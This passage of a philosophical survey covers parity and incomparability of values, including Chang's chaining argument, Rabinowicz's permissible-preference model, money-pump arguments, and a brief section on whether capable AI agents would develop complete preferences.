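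A fourth relation is possible only if "comparable" means more than "better, worse or equal". Chang explains comparability partly through positive relations, as we saw, and partly through evaluative differences. Two equally good things have an evaluative difference of zero, while two incomparable things have none, not even zero. Things on a par must then have a nonzero difference that favours neither. Lengths never differ in this way, so the idea needs an explanation. Chang calls her 2002 argument only half of the case for parity, and the other half is to say what the fourth relation is.

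### Rough equality and parity

Parfit and Griffin had already written about rough equality, but Chang thinks Parfit's idea leaves the trichotomy thesis almost intact. On her reading, he recognises six relations, because one thing can be better than, worse than or equal to another either precisely or roughly. Any two comparable things are still related in just one of these three ways, even if only roughly.

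Parfit later wrote of "imprecise" equality in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016). In *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion* (2022), Chang says that Parfit started from the value of a single thing and denied that this value has an exact place on a line, as a number does. She starts from the difference between two things and considers the value of each by itself less important. She recalls that Parfit once asked her whether to mention differences in a lecture he was preparing, and that she urged him to, partly to bring his view closer to hers.

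Parity may be closer to Parfit's imprecise equality than Chang allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Parfit's notions as too elusive to say exactly how they differ from parity, and reports that Rabinowicz defines the two in the same way. It also lists Griffin among the philosophers who explain apparent incommensurability by vagueness, so his rough equality may not be a further relation.

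### From Talentlessi to Michelangelo

Suppose that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other and that they are not equally creative. Chang imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor, each slightly worse than the one before in one respect of creativity. She then argues back up the series, from Talentlessi to Michelangelo.

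1. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because Mozart is more creative.
2. A series of sculptors leads from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, and each differs from the one before by a small amount in a single respect.
3. Between two very different things, a small difference in a single respect cannot turn comparability into incomparability.
4. So Mozart is comparable with the second sculptor in the series, therefore with the third, and eventually with Michelangelo.
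5. Since none of the three familiar relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, they are comparable in a fourth way. They are on a par.

Most of the dispute is about the third step, the **Difference Principle**. The argument does not assume that comparability is transitive, and in a partial order it need not be. In the diagram of outings, the walk and the museum are both comparable with the boat trip but not with each other. If comparability were transitive, the argument would not need the series, because Talentlessi is comparable with both Mozart and Michelangelo.

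Chang defends the principle mainly by its intuitive appeal. She asks how a slight change in a single respect to either a career in hang gliding or one in corporate law could make the two comparable or incomparable. Her idea of an evaluative difference makes this seem even stranger, since a slight change that made the careers incomparable would leave no difference between them, not even a difference of zero.

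Chang concludes that a difference in kind does not by itself prevent comparison, since we can almost always compare a fine example of one kind with a very poor example of another. Mozart worked in music and Talentlessi in sculpture, yet Mozart is plainly the more creative. The difference between music and sculpture is therefore not enough to make Mozart and Michelangelo incomparable.

Chang grants that a long series of small changes may introduce a new kind of value. A lawyer's salary might rise from the American median income to $515,600, the average for the richest 1 per cent. At some point the career starts to offer membership of the upper class, so the careers at the two ends no longer have the same kinds of value. We can sometimes repair the series by giving the earlier careers a little of the new value. We can also improve one career while making the other worse, so that neither has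 to change as much. Chang needs only one pair for which the series works.

### The principle applied to two careers

In the two-careers example, music beats law at every weight once law's income score falls from 8 to below about 6.67. We can then raise that score in steps of 0.1 and track law's lead over music at the lowest and highest weights.

| Law's income | Law's lead at weight 0.4 | Law's lead at weight 0.6 | Result |
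|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | −1.40 | −0.10 | Music is better |
| 6.6 | −1.36 | −0.04 | Music is better |
| 6.7 | −1.32 | +0.02 | Unranked |
| 8 | −0.80 | +0.80 | Unranked |

The step from 6.6 to 6.7 is a small difference in one respect, but it takes the careers from ranked to unranked. If unranked careers are incomparable, the Difference Principle is false here. If they count as comparable, the principle holds, but then we have assumed that law and music are comparable, which the chaining argument was supposed to prove.

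The example also explains how such a small step can matter. No score jumps between 6.6 and 6.7, but the reasonable weights no longer all give the same ranking. Similarly, a jury that must be unanimous can lose its verdict when one juror changes her mind, perhaps because of a minor piece of evidence. Anyone who thinks that law is better only when it is better at every reasonable weight should expect comparability to end this way.

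A defender of parity can reply that law and music at these incomes are still related, since a raise of 2 points would put law ahead and a cut of 1.4 would put music ahead. Pairs that no change could bring into a ranking don't seem to be related in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carlson argued in 2010 that parity can be defined using only better, worse and equally good, which would let someone accept parity and keep the trichotomy thesis. If he is right, people who believe in incomparability could agree that many pairs are on a par in his sense and dispute only whether parity is a further positive relation.

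### Is the argument a sorites?

The chaining argument has the form of a sorites, with the Difference Principle as the premise that one more small step never matters. Chang answers that a sound argument can have this form. For example, zero is a natural number, and if any number is natural so is the next, so all the numbers we reach by adding one are natural. The form is a problem only if the key word is vague, and she doubts that "comparable" is, because things can be more or less bald but are either comparable or not. She admits that this may not be decisive, so she also relies on her argument that hard cases are not borderline cases of "better".

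If a word doesn't come in degrees, that is only weak evidence that it is exact. We don't usually call one living thing more alive than another, yet it can be unclear whether a dying animal is still alive.

Elson objects that even if Chang is right that hard cases are not borderline cases, "comparable with Mozart" may still be vague. Mozart and Michelangelo could be definitely incomparable while some lesser sculptors are borderline cases of being comparable with Mozart. The hard zone would then have vague edges, a possibility Broome tried to rule out with his collapsing principle. In the two-careers example, suppose again that it is vague whether the reasonable weights stop at 0.6 or at 0.59. Then it is vague whether music is better than law at an income of 6.7, but at 8 the careers are definitely unranked.

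If "comparable" is vague, that would also explain why the Difference Principle is so attractive. No single small step would seem to end comparability, just as no single pound seems to make a person rich, so we would find the principle plausible even if it were false.

If instead the zone of incomparability has sharp edges, the chaining argument is not a sorites. But then some small step does end comparability, so anyone who believes in such a zone already rejects the Difference Principle. Elson concludes that the argument depends entirely on defending the principle, and that the chain of sculptors adds nothing. He grants that he has not shown that parity is impossible, or even that the argument is definitely a sorites. To show that it is, we would have to know independently that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable, as we know that a person with a million pounds is rich.

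### Does the principle beg the question?

Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, argues that a series of small steps can create a need to weigh one respect against another. He compares a career that scores 10 for salary and 5 for working environment with one that scores 5 and 10. The series leading up to the first career begins with one that scores 1 and 5, which is worse than the second career in both respects. Once its salary score passes 5, each career is better in one respect, so we have to weigh salary against environment, and the two sides dispute whether we can. Boot suspects that Talentlessi is likewise worse than Mozart in every respect, in which case comparing them would involve no weighing either.

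Chang limits the principle to comparisons that weigh one respect against another, so she could start the series with a career that already has the higher salary. Boot replies that if its salary lead is only a few cents, we can ignore it, but we can't infer anything about larger leads from this. If the lead is large enough to matter, anyone who says the other career is still better is assuming that we can weigh the two respects.

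The second half of this reply shows only that we can weigh income against fulfilment in some cases. When law's income is 6.5, law leads music by 2.5 points of income and music leads by 4 points of fulfilment. Neither lead is trivial, yet music is better at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6. People who believe in incomparability can accept this and still deny that we get a definite result in other cases.

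Boot's last point is more damaging. At some step along the series, either career becomes a rational choice even though the two are not equally good. Raz and others treat this as a mark of incomparability. If the Difference Principle rules out incomparability here, it assumes what Chang has to prove. Boot grants that she could make the same objection to her opponents. He thinks the burden of proof falls on her because she wants to replace a widely accepted view, but his argument does not depend on that.

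Andersson (2016), in *Parity and Comparability*, also suspects that the principle begs the question, and adds that it leaves very little room for incomparability. The principle makes a thing comparable with Mozart whenever a chain of small differences connects it to something comparable with him. Nearly everything has such a chain, since we can usually imagine a version of a thing so poor that it is clearly worse than Mozart.

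Chang allows that a small difference in one respect can sometimes turn incomparability into comparability. Suppose, as many economists of the 1930s held, that we cannot weigh one person's well-being against another's. We can still say that a state of affairs is better if at least one person is better off and nobody is worse off, which economists call the Pareto rule. If your well-being is 10 and mine is 9 in one state, and yours is 9 and mine is 10 in another, the rule leaves the states incomparable. If yours then rises to 10 in the second state, that state becomes better than the first. Chang therefore restricts the principle to respects that can be balanced against one another, and holds that hard cases often involve such respects.

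The restriction is hard to apply to a range of weights. The Pareto rule gives the same ranking as a range from 0 to 1. A range from 0.01 to 0.99 allows some balancing, since a gain of 100 points to you then outweighs a loss of 1 point to me at every weight. On her view, it seems, the two original states would now be on a par, although each is still ahead at some weights. She could accept this, because there is a principled line between "no gain is ever enough" and "some gain is enough". But then a pair can go from incomparable to on a par without any change in how either state fares against the other.

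The same difficulty arises in recent work on vectors. Padoan, in *On the Possibility of Parity* (2026), uses the chaining argument to support her claim that only values with several dimensions allow parity. She models such values as vectors, which are lists of numbers with one number for each dimension. The pairs (8, 4) and (4, 8) in the two-careers example are vectors, and a small difference in a single respect is a small change to one number. She holds that Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par because both are creative and each is better than the other in some dimensions of creativity but not in all.

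This condition picks out the pairs that the Pareto rule leaves unranked, which Chang used as her example of incomparability. It also seems too broad. For example, a legal career that scores (4.1, 4) is barely ahead of music on income and far behind on fulfilment, but the condition would put the two on a par. A list of scores does not specify how much each dimension counts, so a theory of parity based on vectors also needs something like a range of weights.

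### Parity that no increase can break

Chang uses parity to solve Parfit's puzzle about populations. In world A, a large number of people have excellent lives. In world B, everyone is slightly less well off but there are many more people, and B seems better than A. If we repeat this step often enough, transitivity leads to the **repugnant conclusion**, that a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than A. Chang replies that somewhere in the series there is a zone in which a world is on a par with the one before it, not better, so transitivity no longer implies that the last world is better than A.

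She uses the Difference Principle again to show that P and Q are not incomparable. She imagines a world P+ with the quality of life of P and the larger population of Q. P+ is better than P, and therefore comparable with it. P+ differs from Q only slightly, in quality of life, so by the principle Q is also comparable with P. Anyone who rejects the principle in the Mozart case will reject it here.

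If P and Q were equally good, adding still more people to Q would make it better than P, and the argument for the repugnant conclusion could continue with the larger world. Chang makes the same objection to Parfit's solution, which also relies on a zone, but one in which each world is imprecisely as good as the one before. The objection also applies to her own solution, since law and music stop being on a par when law's income reaches 10. To block the argument, parity must be persistent, meaning that it continues to hold however many people we add. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she admits that parity is not persistent in general but suggests that it may be in a series like Parfit's.

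She also describes a series that seems not to need persistence. It begins with 1,000 people who have upper-class lives. Each step adds one person and slightly lowers everyone's quality of life, until about 1,050 people have lower-class lives. The last world seems worse than the first, although a vast number of lower-class lives might be better than 1,000 upper-class ones. If some step leads only to a world on a par with the one before, adding more people could restore the argument. But its conclusion would then concern a much larger population and might no longer be false, so ordinary parity may be enough to block the original argument.

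The encyclopedia notes that persistent parity appears to conflict with the intuitions behind the chaining argument, in which enough small changes break parity. The two are formally consistent, because the changes in a chain can make an option worse instead of better. If we remove people from Q until only a few are left, Q becomes clearly worse than P, even if adding people could never make it better than P.

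The conflict returns when we ask where persistent parity begins. If extra people always add to the score for numbers, without limit, parity can persist only if the range of weights on numbers goes down to 0. But if it went down to 0 throughout the series, B would not be better than A, and Chang finds it implausible that every world is on a par with the one before. So the lowest weight must be above 0 early in the series and 0 in the zone of persistent parity, although the quality of life falls only slightly at each step. At some point, a slight drop in quality would decide whether any number of extra people could make up for the next slight drop. This is at least as hard to believe as the claim that a small raise could make two careers incomparable. Chang allows that there may be indeterminacy around the zone, so that no step marks its edge. But if she can say this about her zone, her opponents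 can say it about a zone of incomparability, as Elson does.

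## Parity as disagreement among permissible preferences, from 2004

Chang's argument by elimination leaves open what the fourth relation is. To explain it, she says that two things on a par differ in value without the difference favouring either, and compares this difference to the distance between two cities. Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, objects that distance is a feature of a pair of cities, so London cannot be "distancier" than Glasgow in the way that one novel can be longer than another. If we explain the distance by a property of each city, such as how far north it lies, the difference again favours one of them.

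Joshua Gert's 2004 article, which introduced the intervals discussed earlier, also contains the simpler idea that two things are on a par when one person may prefer the first and another the second without either making a mistake.

### What we ought to prefer and what we may prefer

Gert's idea belongs to the tradition of **fitting-attitude analysis**, on which a thing is valuable if it is fitting to favour it. A person is admirable, for example, if it is fitting to admire her. In 1889 the philosopher Franz Brentano applied the analysis to comparisons, holding that one thing is better than another if it is correct to prefer it. If a preference were just a judgement that one thing is better, this analysis would be circular. Rabinowicz avoids this by treating a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another for reasons.

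Earlier versions of the analysis covered only the attitudes we ought to have. Gert added a second level, the attitudes we may have. On his account, x is better than y if and only if we are rationally required to prefer x, and the two are equally good if we are rationally required to be indifferent between them. If we may rationally prefer x and may also rationally prefer y, neither preference nor indifference is required, so x and y can be on a par.

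Gert defines parity more narrowly. He also requires that anything better than one of the two things be better than the other, because he thought parity would otherwise cover too many pairs. Rabinowicz rejects this condition because a slightly improved legal career is better than the original one but need not be better than the musical one.

Rabinowicz adds incomparability by allowing that a person may have no preferential attitude at all towards a pair of options. Someone who is indifferent can easily pick either option, but someone with a gap in her preferences sees reasons on both sides that she cannot balance, and if she has to choose, she does so without resolving the conflict. Two things are incomparable if reason requires such a gap, as it might for a person and a state of affairs. He finds it harder to say whether any two things of the same kind are incomparable, and suggests cases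 like *Sophie's Choice*, in which a mother must decide which of her two children will live. Perhaps she should neither prefer one child's survival nor be indifferent, but he is unsure whether this requirement comes from reason or morality.

### A set of rankings

In Rabinowicz's model, a **permissible preference ordering** is a ranking of all the options that a person may rationally hold. Each ordering must be transitive but may contain gaps. Let K be the set of all permissible orderings, and assume that there is at least one. Then:

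- x is better than y if and only if every ordering in K puts x above y.
- x and y are equally good if and only if every ordering in K ties them.
- x and y are on a par if and only if some ordering in K puts x above y and another puts y above x.
- x and y are incomparable if and only if every ordering in K has a gap between them.

The economist Amartya Sen had used the overlap of several rankings since the 1970s, but his rankings represented different evaluative views, and each one covered every pair of options.

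Since each ordering ranks all the options together, the model avoids the problems that intervals had. Three orderings are enough to represent the six jobs that no intervals could fit. Each ordering puts 60% of the weight on a different one of pay, interest and free time, and 20% on each of the other two. The job high in both pay and interest then ranks above the pay job and the interest job in all three orderings, but below the free-time job in the ordering that favours free time.

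Betterness is transitive in this model because each ordering is transitive. If every ordering puts x above y and y above z, every ordering also puts x above z. Parity is not transitive, since law is on a par with music and music is on a par with improved law, but improved law is better than law. Carlson argues more generally that if x is on a par with y, then y is on a par with x, so if parity were transitive, x would be on a par with itself.

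Many philosophers think that "better" is transitive because of what the word means. Rabinowicz admits that in his model it is transitive only because reason requires transitive preferences, which is easier to doubt. In 2012 he reinterpreted preference to meet this and other objections. A preference is now a difference between two attitudes instead of one attitude towards a pair, so preferring x to y means favouring x more than y. Preferences are then transitive because of what "more" means.

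### Fifteen relations

There are four possible attitudes toward any two items x and y: preferring x, preferring y, being indifferent, and having a preferential gap. Each is either permissible or not, which gives 16 combinations. Since at least one attitude must be permissible, 15 remain.

| Permissible attitudes | Number of combinations | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Only preferring x | 1 | x is better |
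| Only preferring y | 1 | x is worse |
| Only indifference | 1 | Equally good |
| Indifference, and preferring one particular item | 2 | That item is at least as good, but neither better nor equally good |
| Preferring x and preferring y, with or without the other two attitudes | 4 | On a par |
| Only a gap | 1 | Incomparable |
| A gap and some other attitudes, but not both preferences | 5 | No standard name |

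The fourth row departs from the usual definitions, on which "at least as good" means "better or equally good". For example, the legal career with an income of 10 ties with music when the weight on income is 0.4 and is ahead at every higher weight up to 0.6, so we may prefer it or be indifferent, but we may not prefer music. We counted this career as better earlier, but in Rabinowicz's model it is only at least as good.

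Some of the 15 relations may never occur. If it is permissible to prefer either of two things, it seems also permissible to be indifferent between them, which would exclude two of the four kinds of parity. The philosopher David Braddon-Mitchell suggested an exception, in which one may prefer either analytic or continental philosophy but it would be irrational to be indifferent between them. If a gap is also always permissible for things on a par, only one kind of parity remains. Rabinowicz leaves these questions open and claims only to list the logical possibilities. The 15 relations are for pairs, and the same method gives hundreds of millions of possible relations for three items.

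### Permissible weights instead of precisifications

We can now read the weights from 0.4 to 0.6 in the two-careers example as the weights a person may rationally put on income. She may prefer law, prefer music, or, if her weight is exactly 0.5, be indifferent, so the careers are on a par. All three premises of the small-improvement argument are then true, whereas two of them were indeterminate when we read the weights as precisifications, that is, as ways of making "better career" exact.

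The arithmetic is the same on both readings, but they have different implications when one person prefers law and another prefers music. If the weights are permissible, neither person is mistaken. If the weights are instead precisifications, and we ought to prefer the better career, then one of the two has the wrong preference at every weight except 0.5, where both should have been indifferent. So it is true that at least one of them is mistaken, but it is indeterminate who. Parity in Gert's sense is therefore a determinate fact about what people may prefer. Many people would say that neither person is mistaken, which favours Gert's reading.

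Chang had already described a similar model, with a set of legitimate ways of valuing the options. Rabinowicz objects that if two things are on a par, neither is better, so it's hard to see how a valuation that ranks one as better could be legitimate. Preferences avoid this problem because someone can prefer one thing without judging it better.

The model also allows a finer test of which options are worth choosing. A third career that scores 5.9 on both income and fulfilment scores 5.9 at every weight. Neither law nor music is better than it, since law falls to 5.6 at one end of the range and music does at the other. A common rule permits choosing any option if no other is better, so it permits the third career. But at every weight either law or music scores at least 6, so nobody with permissible preferences would put the third career first. Rabinowicz considers a stricter rule that excludes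 it, on which an option is worth choosing only if some permissible ordering puts nothing above it.

K need not have sharp boundaries. In Rabinowicz's 2009 version, it can be vague which orderings are permissible, just as it could be vague which weights were reasonable. The boundary between parity and betterness is then vague too, but parity is not itself a kind of vagueness.

### Degrees of commensurability

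A legal career with an income of 9.9 and one with an income of 8 are both on a par with music, although the first is much closer to being better than music. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, therefore propose that incommensurability comes in degrees. They find it hard to say whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius, a little easier if Chopin replaces Bach, easier still with Schumann, and easy with Salieri. In their model, the larger the share of permissible orderings that put x above y, the closer x is to being better than y. If the share is just below 1, x is "almost better".

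In the two-careers example, improved law (8.5, 4) scores higher than music when the weight on income is above about 0.47. If we spread the weights evenly from 0.4 to 0.6, improved law beats music on about 65% of them, compared with 50% for the original legal career and 98% for one with an income of 9.9. The 65% matches the fuzzy degree we calculated earlier, but it means something different. For the fuzzy theorist, it is true to a degree of about 0.65 that improved law is better than music, whereas for Hájek and Rabinowicz this is simply false, even though 65% of permissible preferences favour improved law.

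They compare the permissible orderings to the members of a jury to explain why "almost better" is not transitive. Population 1 is a group of people who spend their lives listening to Bach. A larger population, 2, listens to Strauss, a still larger one, 3, to the saxophonist Kenny G, and the largest, 4, to the local army band. All the jurors think a slight loss of musical quality is worth it if enough extra people listen, unless the music turns into muzak, which no number of listeners can make up for. The jurors disagree about where in the sequence that happens.

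| Juror | Where muzak begins | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| First | The army band | 3, 2, 1, 4 |
| Second | Kenny G | 2, 1, 4, 3 |
| Third | Strauss | 1, 4, 3, 2 |

Two of the three jurors put each population above the one before it, but all three put the first above the last. With 11 populations and 10 jurors, nine jurors would favour each step, but all 10 would still put the first population above the last. Hájek and Rabinowicz think this explains the appeal of the argument for the repugnant conclusion, since we easily mistake "almost better" for "better".

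Their solution has a drawback, as they show. If a permissible ordering is complete and ranks the last population below the first, then at some step it must imply that no number of people can outweigh a slight loss of quality. Chang's persistent parity required a similar break in value, and here each permissible preference has its own. They suggest that at such a point a life may lose something that is all or nothing, such as the ability to flourish. *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle* (2024) welcomes the degrees as an improvement on Parfit's imprecise equality, but argues that they avoid the repugnant conclusion only with serious drawbacks, partly because another argument supports that conclusion with weaker and more compelling assumptions.

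### Where the measure comes from

The 65% figure depends on spreading the weights evenly, which nothing in the example requires. We could equally describe a person's weighting by how many points of fulfilment she would give up for a point of income. This rate runs from about 0.67 to 1.5, and if we spread it evenly, improved law is ahead on 73% of the permissible orderings. If we evenly spread the opposite rate, points of income per point of fulfilment, the share is 55%. Even the original legal career, which was level with music, is ahead on 60% using the first rate and 40% using the second.

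Hájek and Rabinowicz begin with a simpler method, counting the orderings. Leaving aside ties, the permissible weights produce three different orderings of law, improved law and music, and two of the three put improved law above music. If a fourth career that scores 6 on both income and fulfilment is added, the weights produce four orderings, and only two put improved law above music. The share falls from two thirds to a half, although neither improved law nor music has changed.

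They also consider giving the orderings unequal weights, since some permissible ways of balancing income and fulfilment may be more reasonable than others. In their general model, a measure assigns a weight to each set of orderings. They choose a measure that fits our judgements about cases as closely as possible. They add that many measures may fit equally well, and that only the features these measures share matter.

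This is a sensible way to build a model, but it limits what we can learn from the degrees. If we chose the measure to match our impression that improved law is fairly close to being better than music, we cannot use the measure as evidence for that impression. We can be more confident in conclusions that hold on every reasonable measure, such as that a higher salary never makes law less close to being better than music, than in any particular figure.

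### Parity defined from "better"

Carlson, whose definition the Stanford Encyclopedia cites from a 2010 article, had already set it out in 2007. He takes "better" as basic and first defines "almost better", in a different sense from Hájek and Rabinowicz's. For Carlson, c is almost better than b if c is not better than b and at least one of two conditions holds:

- everything better than c is better than b
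- everything worse than b is worse than c.

Two things, a and b, are on a par if neither is better than the other and some third thing is either better than one and almost better than the other, or worse than one and almost worse than the other.

In the two-careers example, the third thing can be the legal career with an income of 10. This career is better than the original legal career because every permissible ordering ranks it higher. It isn't better than music, because the two tie at a weight of 0.4, but anything better than it is also better than music. It is therefore almost better than music, so the original legal career and music are on a par.

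The definition makes exact the idea that law and music are related because a raise would put law ahead, but it does not settle whether they are comparable. Carlson's argument for comparability uses a strengthened version of Chang's chaining argument. He admits that a convinced trichotomist will reject its first step, from a pair in which one thing is better to a nearly identical pair in which neither is. A trichotomist can accept that the definition picks out an interesting class of pairs and still call them all incomparable. Carlson claims only that if parity exists, this is how to define it.

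Rabinowicz argues that no such definition can work if parity concerns permissible preferences. Even if we know which preferences are required for every pair of options, we can't tell whether opposite preferences are permissible for the remaining pairs or whether no preference is. He describes a set of three items, x, y and z, in which z is better than x and no other item is better than any other. Carlson's definition puts x and y on a par, but it might be impermissible to prefer either or to be indifferent between them. Carlson can answer that his definition ranges over all possible bearers of value, not just three. This removes the simplest counterexamples but does not answer the general argument, which depends on accepting the fitting-attitude analysis.

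### A fourth preference relation

Gert and Rabinowicz both claim to explain parity without adding to the three familiar preference relations of preferring, dispreferring and being indifferent. In 2013 Johan Gustafsson questioned whether those three are enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that Chang's reasoning about value applies equally to preferences, so anyone who accepts it should also accept a fourth preference relation.

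Suppose someone has no preference between a coffee and a tea, and still has none when the tea is made slightly more fragrant. By the small-improvement argument, she is not indifferent. She does prefer the coffee to a very bad tea, which could be improved in small steps until it is as good as the tea she was offered. If a small step cannot take her from having a preferential attitude to having none, she must have some attitude to the original pair other than preferring the coffee, preferring the tea or being indifferent. In Rabinowicz's model, there would be a gap here instead.

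*Value and Preference Relations* (2016) sets out the principle behind Gustafsson's objection, that every value relation has a corresponding preference relation. Better corresponds to preferring and equally good to indifference, but in Rabinowicz's model parity corresponds to no single attitude. Gustafsson proposes instead that two things are on a par when we ought to have the fourth attitude, preferential parity, towards them. He maintains that this still allows different preferences to be permissible in some cases. At first sight it does not, because someone who simply prefers law to music would lack the attitude that parity requires.

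The objection is strong against anyone who uses the chaining argument to show that parity exists and Rabinowicz's model to explain what it is. Rabinowicz does not do both, since he says he is only showing that parity is conceptually possible, not defending Chang's arguments. He can reject the chaining argument for both value and preference and rely on the idea that people may permissibly differ. He would then need an independent reason to say that opposite preferences are permissible in hard cases, whereas Chang offered an argument for comparability. If he also accepted the fourth attitude, the model would still work, with 31 possible relations instead of 15.

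### What makes an ordering permissible

Everything in the model depends on K. On the fitting-attitude analysis, music is not worse than law because a preference for music is permissible, so it would be circular to say that the preference is permissible because music is not worse. The explanation would instead have to come from the careers' income and fulfilment, and from the range of ways in which a reasonable person could balance them.

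Judgements about particular cases can still help us find the range. If a legal career with an income of 10.5 is clearly better than music, no permissible weight on income can be as low as 0.38. We might discover K this way even if such judgements are not what makes its orderings permissible. But if a theorist can give no other reason for excluding 0.38, the analysis seems to reverse the order of explanation, since the career's being better explains why we ought to prefer it.

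Not every reason to prefer something bears on its value. If an eccentric offers you a fortune for preferring the worse of two novels, you have an excellent reason to prefer it, but that doesn't make it the better novel. Philosophers call this the wrong kind of reason. Defenders of the analysis have to exclude such reasons without defining them as reasons that have no bearing on which novel is better. Hájek and Rabinowicz use "permissible" to mean only "not unfitting", and note that an unfitting preference might still be morally or legally permissible. That is the sense the analysis needs, but a critic can ask how we recognise a fitting preference without already knowing which things are better.

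Chang does not accept that claims about value are claims about which preferences are permissible. In *Parity, interval value, and choice* (2005), her reply to Gert, she distinguishes three senses of "rationally permissible" and argues that, with these separated, parity has a practical role that the three familiar relations cannot fill. If she is right, then even if two careers are on a par exactly when people may prefer either, the permission would be a consequence of parity, not an explanation of it.

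## Incomplete rankings in sequences of choices and under risk, from 2010

If people may prefer either of two careers, they may presumably choose either. The rule that permits any option as long as no other is better seems harmless for a single choice, but following it over several choices can leave a person with something worse than she started with.

Suppose someone has the improved legal career, A+ = (8.5, 4), and a friend offers to swap it for the musical career, B = (4, 8). B is not worse, so she may accept, and she does. The friend then offers the original legal career, A = (8, 4), in exchange for B. A is not worse than B, so she accepts again. She now has A, which is worse than A+. If the friend offers to return A+ for a small fee, she will prefer to pay it, and the friend can then repeat the swaps. Philosophers call this a **money pump**.

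This can't happen with ties, because if A+ and B tied, B would be better than A and she would refuse the second swap. But the money pump is weaker than the one used against people with cyclic preferences, who prefer every trade they make. She can refuse either swap without going against any preference, and if she tossed a coin each time she would end up with A only one time in four. The dispute is about whether a theory of rational choice should even permit the route from A+ to A.

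### Reasons to refuse the second swap

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Nien-hê Hsieh with one defence, that a person who keeps switching careers misunderstands what makes a career worth choosing, since success takes continued effort. That is true of careers, but the pump works equally well with holidays or bottles of wine.

Broome's defence, from 2000, is more general. When the woman chose music over the improved legal career, she also decided in favour of music over any less attractive legal career, so she should stick with music. She may change her mind if she disowns her earlier choice. She then ends up worse off than she could have been, but Broome denies that this is always irrational. He finds her puzzling only if she endorses both choices at once. This explains why a change of mind need not be irrational, but it does not prevent losses, because someone who disowned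 all their earlier choices would lose as much money as someone who never thought about them. Chang's defence is that committing to music creates a new reason to keep it.

She can protect herself with a simple rule of never taking an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Under this rule, she must refuse A once she has given up A+. Elliott Thornley defended the rule in a forum post, *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), and Sami Petersen worked out a formal version of the defence the same year for agents who choose between whole plans. Someone who foresees both swaps has three plans, which end in A+, B and A. She can reject the plan that ends in A because another plan gives her A+.

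The rule never makes her act against a preference, as long as she can always keep what she has. Suppose someone offers her an option that is better than her current one but worse than one she once turned down. Her current option would then also be worse than the one she turned down, so the rule would have stopped her from taking it.

Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) rejects defences of this kind. He holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still available, not on how one came to have them. Suppose two musicians can each switch to A. One gave up A+ to become a musician, and the other was never offered A+. They now face the same options, yet the rule forbids the first to switch and permits the second. If the past is irrelevant, both may switch, and a person who began with A+ can end up with A without ever choosing irrationally. Gustafsson concludes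 that rational preferences are complete.

His principle is plausible when the options ahead are ranked, since nobody should stay in a worse career because of what she gave up for it. It is less plausible when they are unranked, because the musician who refuses A gives up nothing she prefers, and her history only settles a choice that her preferences left open. Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, reaches a similar view from a puzzle about choosing between a scuba-diving holiday and a safari. He argues that an agent with incomplete preferences can choose rationally over time, and that the relation between preference and permission is more complicated than people usually assume. The money pump therefore gives a person with unranked options a good reason to remember her choices or make plans, but not a decisive reason to rank everything.

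### Would a capable agent fill in its gaps?

Once the musician has given up A+, she refuses A every time, just as she would if she thought music better. Writers on the online forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum have argued about whether reasons like this would lead a capable AI agent to have complete preferences. Some had assumed that it must have them, because an agent that did not maximise a single score could be exploited. Thornley replied that no theorem shows this, since an agent with gaps in its preferences can follow the rule and never lose anything.

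John Wentworth and David Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), appeal to what an agent could gain by filling the gaps in its preferences. They model an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members can each veto a change. In the careers example, one member could give income a weight of 0.4 and another 0.6. Suppose the agent's present job scores 5 on both income and fulfilment. The agent expects an offer of either a better-paid job or a more fulfilling one, and thinks the two equally likely.

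| Job | Score at weight 0.4 | Score at weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Present job (5, 5) | 5 | 5 |
| Better-paid job (9, 2) | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| More fulfilling job (2, 9) | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| Even chance of the two new jobs | 5.5 | 5.5 |

If the members use their vetoes, the agent turns down either offer and stays at 5. Agreeing in advance to accept whichever offer comes raises each member's expected score to 5.5. An agent with a single weight of 0.5 would also accept either offer, so this agreement makes the committee act as if its preferences were complete. More generally, if the members can agree to toss coins, any policy that cannot be improved for all of them at once maximises a fixed weighted sum of their expected scores.

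This is a strong argument about committees. But an agent can have a gap in its preferences without containing two parties who each want something, and Thornley's rule prevents exploitation without any deal. Petersen also considered whether following such a rule would gradually complete an agent's preferences, and argued that it need not. The deal is attractive only if an even chance of getting either new job is better than the present job, even though neither new job is better than the present one. Whether this is possible depends on how we should rank gambles whose prizes are unranked.

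### Hare's coin toss

Caspar Hare raised this question in *Take the sugar* (2010) with a puzzle now called **opaque sweetening**. You choose X or Y, and a fair coin decides what you get. X gives A+ on heads and B+ on tails, where B+ is the improved musical career, (4, 8.5). Y gives B on heads and A on tails. Hare's chooser has no preference between A+ and B, or between B+ and A, and Hare says this attitude may be one of "tortured ambivalence".

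| Weight on income | X's lead on heads (A+ minus B) | X's lead on tails (B+ minus A) | X's average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.6 | +1.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | +1.1 | −0.6 | 0.25 |

Whether the coin lands heads or tails, the two prizes are unranked, so neither outcome favours X. But X's average score is 0.25 higher than the other option's at every weight. Hare thinks you should choose X, or "take the sugar".

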